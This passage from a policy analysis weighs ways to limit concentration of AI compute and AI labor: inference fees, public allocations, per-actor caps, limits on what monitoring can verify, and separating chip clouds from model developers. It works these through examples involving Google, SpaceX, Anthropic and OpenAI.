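A government could also make inference more expensive. *LLM Harms* (2025) mentions cap-and-trade for FLOP, in which a regulator fixes a total and companies trade permits. The paper discusses this for training, but a regulator could also require permits for inference or charge a fee for it.

At a fee of $1 per million tokens, the owner of the 870,000-chip fleet, which processes about 50 trillion tokens a day, would pay $50 million a day, or $18 a year for each of its billion users. An AI worker would cost an extra $2.70 a day. If the owner used the whole fleet for its own project for three months, the fee would come to $4.5 billion, about as much as the lost revenue in the earlier example, so the total cost would roughly double. A very rich company could still pay that, but a poorer rival might have to give up, so a fee could increase concentration unless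 smaller users were exempt. Permits have the same weakness if one buyer can acquire most of them.

If a model becomes more efficient and needs a tenth of the computation per token, a charge on FLOP falls by 90%, while a charge on tokens stays the same. But developers could halve the charge on tokens for the same work by changing what a token is, so that each one holds twice as much text.

With a public allocation, the government would reserve part of each large fleet for people other than its owner. A tenth of the 870,000 chips could produce about 5 trillion tokens a day, enough to give 200 million adults 25,000 tokens each per day. It could instead supply universities, courts and small firms with 1.8 million AI workers. The owner would still direct the other 90%, and whoever handed out the public share would gain influence. If people could sell their allowances, large companies might buy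 many of them back.

The table applies all of these designs to the four cases, using the same example numbers.

| Design | Service with a billion users | Fleet on its owner's project | 100,000 small businesses | Model ten times cheaper to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips per actor | Must shrink or split | At most 10 million workers | No effect | Limit allows ten times the work |
| 10^20 FLOP/s per system | Allowed if each conversation counts separately | Restricted only if the copies' work is connected | No effect | Limit allows ten times the work |
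| 16 H100s per unmonitored facility | Allowed with monitoring | Allowed, except for banned research | No effect | Ten times the work, if the research behind it is legal |
| 20% internal use | Allowed | At most 3.7 million workers | Need an exemption | Limit allows ten times the internal work |
| $1 per million tokens | $18 per user a year | $4.5 billion for three months | Hard to collect | Same charge per token |
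| 10% public allocation | Loses a tenth of its capacity | About 16 million workers | May receive extra capacity | Both shares do ten times the work |

The best candidates for limiting concentration are a cap on each actor's share of compute and a cap on how much AI labor one actor may direct. The share cap is cruder but much easier to check.

### Which limits a regulator could check

Many tools for measuring inference already exist because companies use them for billing. Ansari's September 2026 paper rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that 15 have a commercial version in use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request and limit how fast a customer can use a model. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a minute, and a higher tier allows 4,000. A regulator could fairly quickly adapt these tools to charge for tokens or limit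 customers' use.

The tools are much less useful against the company that operates them. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 as adequate against a user with few resources, but only two against a deployer with moderate resources. One proves that a model ran in a protected environment, and Ansari expects it to be available for ordinary inference in two or three years. The other makes it hard to tamper with the record of a model's actions. Neither shows how many copies of a model a company is running for itself.

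Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer could do more, but they are far too slow for the largest models, and Ansari estimates that they are five to ten years away. These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person rated seven of the 20 tools and gave five of them the same rating.

Counting chips is easier than measuring what they do. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000, but would struggle to find those with fewer than 100. To enforce a limit on each actor's chips, a regulator would also need cloud companies' records of who rents which chips, but it wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and doubts that existing privacy law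 clearly allows it.

An internal-use limit could rely on some of the same records. An inspector could use billing data to count the chips that serve outside customers and treat the rest as internal. The company would have to prove that its customers were real, perhaps through random checks, but it could keep their conversations private. Inspectors would still need physical access or reliable records from the chips to confirm the total number of chips.

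Nobody meters the small businesses that run open-weight models on their own machines, so any of these caps would need to exempt operators below a certain size. A large actor could use the exemption by splitting its fleet across thousands of small sites, because separate copies of a model need little contact with each other. Matching the 870,000-chip fleet with eight chips per site would take almost 109,000 sites. It would be difficult to hide that many purchases, electricity bills and staff, but 1,000 sites, running about 165,000 AI workers in total, might escape notice.

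## What separating chips, cloud and models does to the same fleet

A cap limits how much AI labor one actor can direct. Structural separation instead stops a company that rents out chips from also developing models. This changes who owns the chips but doesn't directly limit how many a developer can use, so the effect on power depends on what the chips' owner can do to the developer.

A fleet of a million H100-equivalents could run about 21 million AI workers at the central rate used earlier. One company could own all the chips and run its own model on them. A developer could rent them from cloud companies that also have models. Or the law could bar cloud companies from the model business and require them to serve every customer on equal terms. In each case someone decides what the chips do, while others may be able to refuse, observe, take the chips back or raise the price.

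### One company that owns everything

Google designs AI chips, rents out computing through Google Cloud and develops the Gemini models. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business, which rents out chips and sells Gemini to companies. Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems. Google's leaders could put a million of those internal chips on one project without any outside company's agreement, and no outside company would see the change in its bills. Google's own staff could object, and a government could step in.

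SpaceX has shown how quickly a single owner can reassign a fleet. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, along with xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. By May it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Colossus 1 alone could run about 6 million AI workers, and the deal put that capacity under Anthropic's direction.

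### A developer that rents from its competitors

Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which have competing AI products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these three could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn enough about its business to compete better, as Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

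Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips, but they decide what most of those chips run. Anthropic has also spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips in different clouds, which weakens any one cloud's threat to refuse service. Suppose a developer rents its million chips from four clouds, 400,000 of them from the largest. If the largest cloud refused to serve it, the developer could still run about 12 million AI workers on the other 600,000 chips. All four clouds could stop the developer by refusing together, but competitors that agree to refuse a customer risk an antitrust suit.

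Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, are easier to leave than its other supply agreements. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds no right for both sides to cancel this way in the others.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), describes a dispute about this clause. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that if computing became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two to three times the price. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX will earn less if computing becomes cheap.

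SpaceX and Anthropic could each hurt the other badly. At full delivery, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX will cost it about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.7 billion a month, so doubling the price would add a cost equal to more than half of that revenue. But a single customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic. If so, SpaceX has a strong reason to keep serving Anthropic.

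Ninety days is also a long time to wait if a developer has suddenly put its AI workers on a dangerous project. In that time, the chips in Colossus 1 could do about 560 million days of human-equivalent work. The cloud provider could cut the power in minutes if it were willing to break the contract. This emergency stop is probably the strongest check that renting adds, because the people who could use it work for another company and the developer's executives can't fire them.

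Most of Anthropic's contracts are harder to end. Forlini reports terms of one to 20 years. In November, Anthropic listed about $895 billion in commitments, of which only about $214 billion, or 24%, depends on unmet conditions or can be terminated. These are Anthropic's payment commitments, but a supplier that signs for 20 years normally gives up its right to leave too.

The cloud provider may not know there is anything to refuse, because the developer's cloud bill and power use could stay the same if it moved all 21 million AI workers from customers' work to its own. The provider might notice less traffic from outside, but that could have innocent explanations.

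Long contracts can even make internal use cheaper. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but it has to keep paying for its chips. If customers leave, the developer still owes rent on the idle chips and loses no revenue by using them itself.

### Models on another company's cloud

Cloud companies also sell developers' models to their own customers. A hospital might use Claude through Amazon without dealing with Anthropic. The developer may lack operational control over the chips that serve these customers.

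Epoch AI estimates that this kind of hosting made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models may have been up to about 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Anthropic pays for the chips, counts all the sales as its own revenue and gives the cloud provider a share. OpenAI didn't pay for Microsoft's chips. It received 20% of the revenue until a renegotiation in April 2026 and has received none since.

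At the same percentages, a developer with a million chips may be unable to redirect 100,000 to 250,000 of them, or 2 to 5 million AI workers, even though they run its model. The developer still influences their work through how it trained the model, and could perhaps withhold the next version. But a cap on how much AI labor one actor directs should count these workers toward whoever gives them their tasks, either the cloud or its customers.

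### Leased data centers and an inference chip

Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the capacity. It has signed leases worth $125.2 billion over five years. Cape Fear Advisors says Anthropic secures the space early and waits to commit to chips until it knows better what it needs.

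A company that rents out chips but has no competing model has less reason to take them back or study its customer's business. In this respect, Anthropic's contracts give it some of what a separation law would require. The partners still manage the buildings, so an outside company would keep the practical ability to switch the chips off.

OpenAI has moved into chip design instead. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), reports the first test results for Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed for inference. Running one of OpenAI's open models on a public benchmark, Jalapeño had higher peak output per kilowatt and shorter delays between tokens than the commercial systems in the comparison. It also did well with the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

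OpenAI still relies on many suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia. Friar says that being able to choose among hardware and providers helps it keep prices down. A chip of its own strengthens OpenAI's bargaining position even while others own the data centers, because OpenAI would have another source of compute for some of its inference if a supplier raised its price or cut deliveries.

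### The case for separation

The legal case for separation comes largely from Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) argues that a dominant platform has a conflict of interest when it competes with businesses that depend on it. American lawmakers addressed the same problem in railroads with the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a financial stake, so that a railroad couldn't favor its own coal over a competitor's.

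Past separations had other aims too, such as making systems more resilient and keeping the media diverse. Khan also stresses that separations are fairly easy to administer. A regulator has to find out whether a company is in a forbidden line of business, which is simpler than checking whether it treated thousands of customers fairly.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes separating clouds from models and applications, and treating computing more like electricity, as a service open to all kinds of users. A cloud provider could then no longer favor its own model when chips were scarce. But it could still choose its customers or charge some of them prohibitive prices, so the paper also recommends requiring providers to give everyone equal access.

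The cloud market is concentrated enough to make this a practical concern. Amazon has 29% of revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025). Competition authorities in the United States, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have all studied the market. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West) cites an FTC warning that companies selling both computing and generative AI might favor themselves and their partners over newcomers. It also cites the FTC's case against Nvidia's attempted purchase of the chip designer Arm, which raised the same worry about access to chip technology.

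*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) turns the idea into a draft bill. Starting a year after passage, no cloud provider could own or control a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, and the separated companies could not share staff or directors. Cloud providers would have to give similar customers the same access, price and quality. They could not offer volume discounts, favor affiliated companies when chips were scarce, or use private information about their customers to compete with them.

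Other proposals include separating clouds from chip design, which is one of Vipra and Myers West's options. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests lawmakers could also stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, or keep model developers out of related markets.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes leaving companies intact and requiring model developers to treat similar customers alike. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) makes much the same recommendation.

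These proposals barely address inference. Narechania and Sitaraman mention that a developer might want to train on one cloud and run its model on another, as a reason to make switching easier. Ramzanali and Rajan define the term in passing. Neither their rule nor the draft cloud bill limits how much inference one customer can buy. The bill would drop a proposed requirement for clouds to report on the training of large models but keep a duty to verify foreign customers' identities.

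### Fleets the draft bill would leave alone

Ramzanali's bill exempts companies that use their own computers and don't rent them out, and acknowledges that this would let companies like Meta keep both their data centers and their models. As drafted, it also seems to let Google keep the half of its chips that it uses itself and go on developing Gemini if it sells its cloud business. On the 2025 estimates, Google would then have about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, well above OpenAI's 1.7 million.

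A separated cloud could have an AI workforce too. The bill allows clouds to use AI to improve their own operations, provided they don't offer it to customers, and sets no limit on the size of that workforce. A cloud could legally use a million chips to design better data centers and cheaper ways to run them, but not to enter another business.

The bill's definition of cloud computing may leave another gap. It is borrowed from a standard definition that refers to a shared pool of resources available on demand, and a long lease of an entire data center, like Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, might not meet it. If it doesn't, SpaceX could keep renting out whole data centers while developing Grok. Lawmakers could fix this with better wording, but they would first have to decide whether they are targeting the conflict of interest or the size of the fleet.

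### When a cloud must serve everyone

A duty to serve makes it harder for a cloud provider to act as a check on its tenants. If the provider must treat all lawful tenants alike, it can't turn away a developer whose AI workforce has grown too big, or one that has taken its AI workers back from its own customers. The provider could set the same maximum for every tenant, since a uniform limit isn't discrimination, but it would have little reason to because its largest tenants bring in so much of its income.

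Removing the duty would create a different problem, because companies that can refuse customers often do so for their own benefit. Ramzanali and Rajan describe how Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a startup with a popular coding agent, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Anthropic's executives said openly that they didn't want to help OpenAI. Anthropic also sells a coding agent that competed with Windsurf's. A cloud company could use its veto over a million chips in the same way. Because three companies earn 62% of cloud revenue, a developer it refused would have few alternatives.

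| Power over the million chips | One integrated company | Developer renting from clouds | Separate layers with equal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct the work | The company | The developer, unless the cloud hosts the model | The developer, unless the cloud hosts the model |
| Refuse service | No outside company | The clouds, within their contracts | The clouds, under rules that apply to everyone |
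| Observe use | The company | The clouds see bills, power and traffic | The clouds see the same but may not use it to compete |
| Reassign the chips | The company | The developer during the lease, the clouds afterwards | The developer during the lease, then another customer |
| Set the price | The company | The two sides negotiate | The clouds publish one price for similar customers |

Buyers offered equal terms can still buy very different amounts of compute. At $2 per chip-hour, close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, eight chips cost about $140,000 a year and a million chips cost about $17.5 billion. A small business renting eight chips and a large developer renting a million could pay the same hourly rate, but the developer would still direct 125,000 times as much AI labor. A ban on volume discounts would help small buyers somewhat, but large developers would still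 have far bigger budgets, since OpenAI alone planned to spend nearly three times the annual cost of a million chips on compute in 2026.

A duty on model developers could spread AI labor more effectively. The duty Ramzanali and Rajan propose would cover a developer's own use of its models as well as its customers' use. If a developer gave its own coding product faster service than a rival's, it would have to justify the difference. Read strictly, the duty might also stop the developer from cutting off all its customers to use the fleet itself.

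But the rule forbids only unreasonable differences in treatment between users in similar situations. A developer could argue that its research project isn't similar to a customer's app. It could also keep serving existing customers and give its own project all the new chips, as in the earlier example of a growing fleet. The neutrality rule would then protect the customers' service without limiting the developer's internal workforce.

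### What separation would cost

Friar argues that designing the model, chip, memory and network together makes inference faster and cheaper. The Jalapeño results partly support this, although Friar has an obvious interest in the argument and gives no figure for the savings. If integration produced 20% more tokens from the same chips, the million-chip fleet could run about 25 million AI workers instead of 21 million, and users might get lower prices.

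If the law forbids it, the 20% loss is real but small for this industry, because developers would make it up in about a month at the ninefold yearly gain in efficiency estimated earlier. Anthropic's success is also evidence that a developer can compete at the frontier while renting several kinds of chips from several clouds.

Renting has its own costs. When Anthropic needed more capacity than its long contracts provided, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute in one quarter at significantly higher prices. Its compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The higher prices reflect urgent demand more than the separation of layers, though an integrated company with spare chips could have avoided some of the cost.

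The loss also depends on which layers lawmakers separate. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that regulators could separate models from chips and clouds but let chips and clouds stay together. Amazon and Google could then keep designing chips for their own data centers. Ramzanali's bill separates clouds from models but doesn't mention chip design, so OpenAI could keep Jalapeño as long as it didn't rent out computing.

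### Two tenants with most of the world's compute

In May 2026 Epoch AI offered a deliberately simple illustration of how concentrated AI compute could become. In it, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute between them and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

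Epoch AI expects that the leading developers' growth will eventually have to slow to the pace of the whole industry unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, so this illustration is not a forecast. It is still a good test of separation, because the two developers could reach 80% while owning very few of the chips, and they would comply fully with a separation law if they stayed out of the cloud business.

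The world had around 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and just 80% of that compute would support about 265 million AI workers. Two companies would still direct the work even if hundreds of clouds owned the chips.

Clouds would also find it harder to refuse tenants as those tenants grew. Suppose two developers each rent 40% of the world's compute, and one cloud supplies a quarter of what one of them uses, which is 10% of the world total. If the cloud turned that developer away, all the other customers except the second developer would have to increase their use by half to take up the freed chips. The obvious replacement would be the second developer, which would then direct half of the world's compute. The refused developer could replace the lost chips only by taking half of those that neither developer was using.

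How each tenant is governed then matters more than who owns the data centers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose the majority of the board. A law that separates clouds from models would not change these arrangements, which affect who can direct Anthropic's AI workers and who can overrule them.

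### Separation, a cap, or both

The table compares the separation rule, including its duty to serve, with the earlier example of a cap at 500,000 H100-equivalents per user. It assumes that lawmakers close the gaps in the draft bill, except the one that lets developers own chips for their own use.

| | Separation alone | Cap alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workers one developer can direct | 21 million on a million chips, more if it gets more chips | About 10 million | About 10 million |
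| Two developers with 80% of world compute | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Outside company able to switch off the chips | Yes, if the developer rents | Yes, if the developer rents | Yes, if the developer rents |
| Cloud takes back chips for its own competing model | Forbidden | Allowed up to the cap | Forbidden |
| Evidence of how many chips a developer uses | Cloud bills for rented chips | Bills for rented chips, the company's records for its own | The same, with clouds that have no competing model |

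Separation adds little to the cap's limit on how much AI labor one actor can direct. The day after a separation law took effect, Google DeepMind might rent the same 1.6 million H100-equivalents it had used the day before, and its leaders would still decide what to run on them. Separation would mainly help DeepMind's competitors, who could rent from the former Google Cloud without worrying that it favored Gemini.

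A cap alone has a different weakness. If an integrated company owns all its chips, a regulator has to rely on the company's own records and on inspections. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud's bills provide a second record, so the developer would need the cloud's help to hide any of them. This safeguard is useful but not strong, because the cloud earns money from every extra chip it rents out.

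The cap also has to apply to a developer's total use across all clouds. A developer could rent 400,000 chips from each of four clouds, stay below 500,000 at every one and direct 33 million AI workers in all. A regulator would need to add up the four bills. Ramzanali's identity checks would only partly help, because they apply to foreign customers and most of the largest developers are American.

Combining the two would settle much of the conflict between a duty to serve and a right to refuse. Cloud companies would have to serve every developer on equal terms up to the cap and refuse everything above it. They could no longer favor some developers over others, and a developer couldn't use its importance as a customer to get an exception. Cloud companies would still have their emergency stop, but the law would need to define when they could use it. Otherwise they might leave it unused for fear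 of a lawsuit, or use it to pressure a tenant.

This combination is hardest to apply to government customers. Ramzanali's bill would also designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure, partly to let the government direct computing capacity to defense under the Defense Production Act. That could be valuable in a real emergency, but it would also give a president a legal way to take chips from other customers. A private cloud would have a hard time refusing, so the cap would have to cover governments too.
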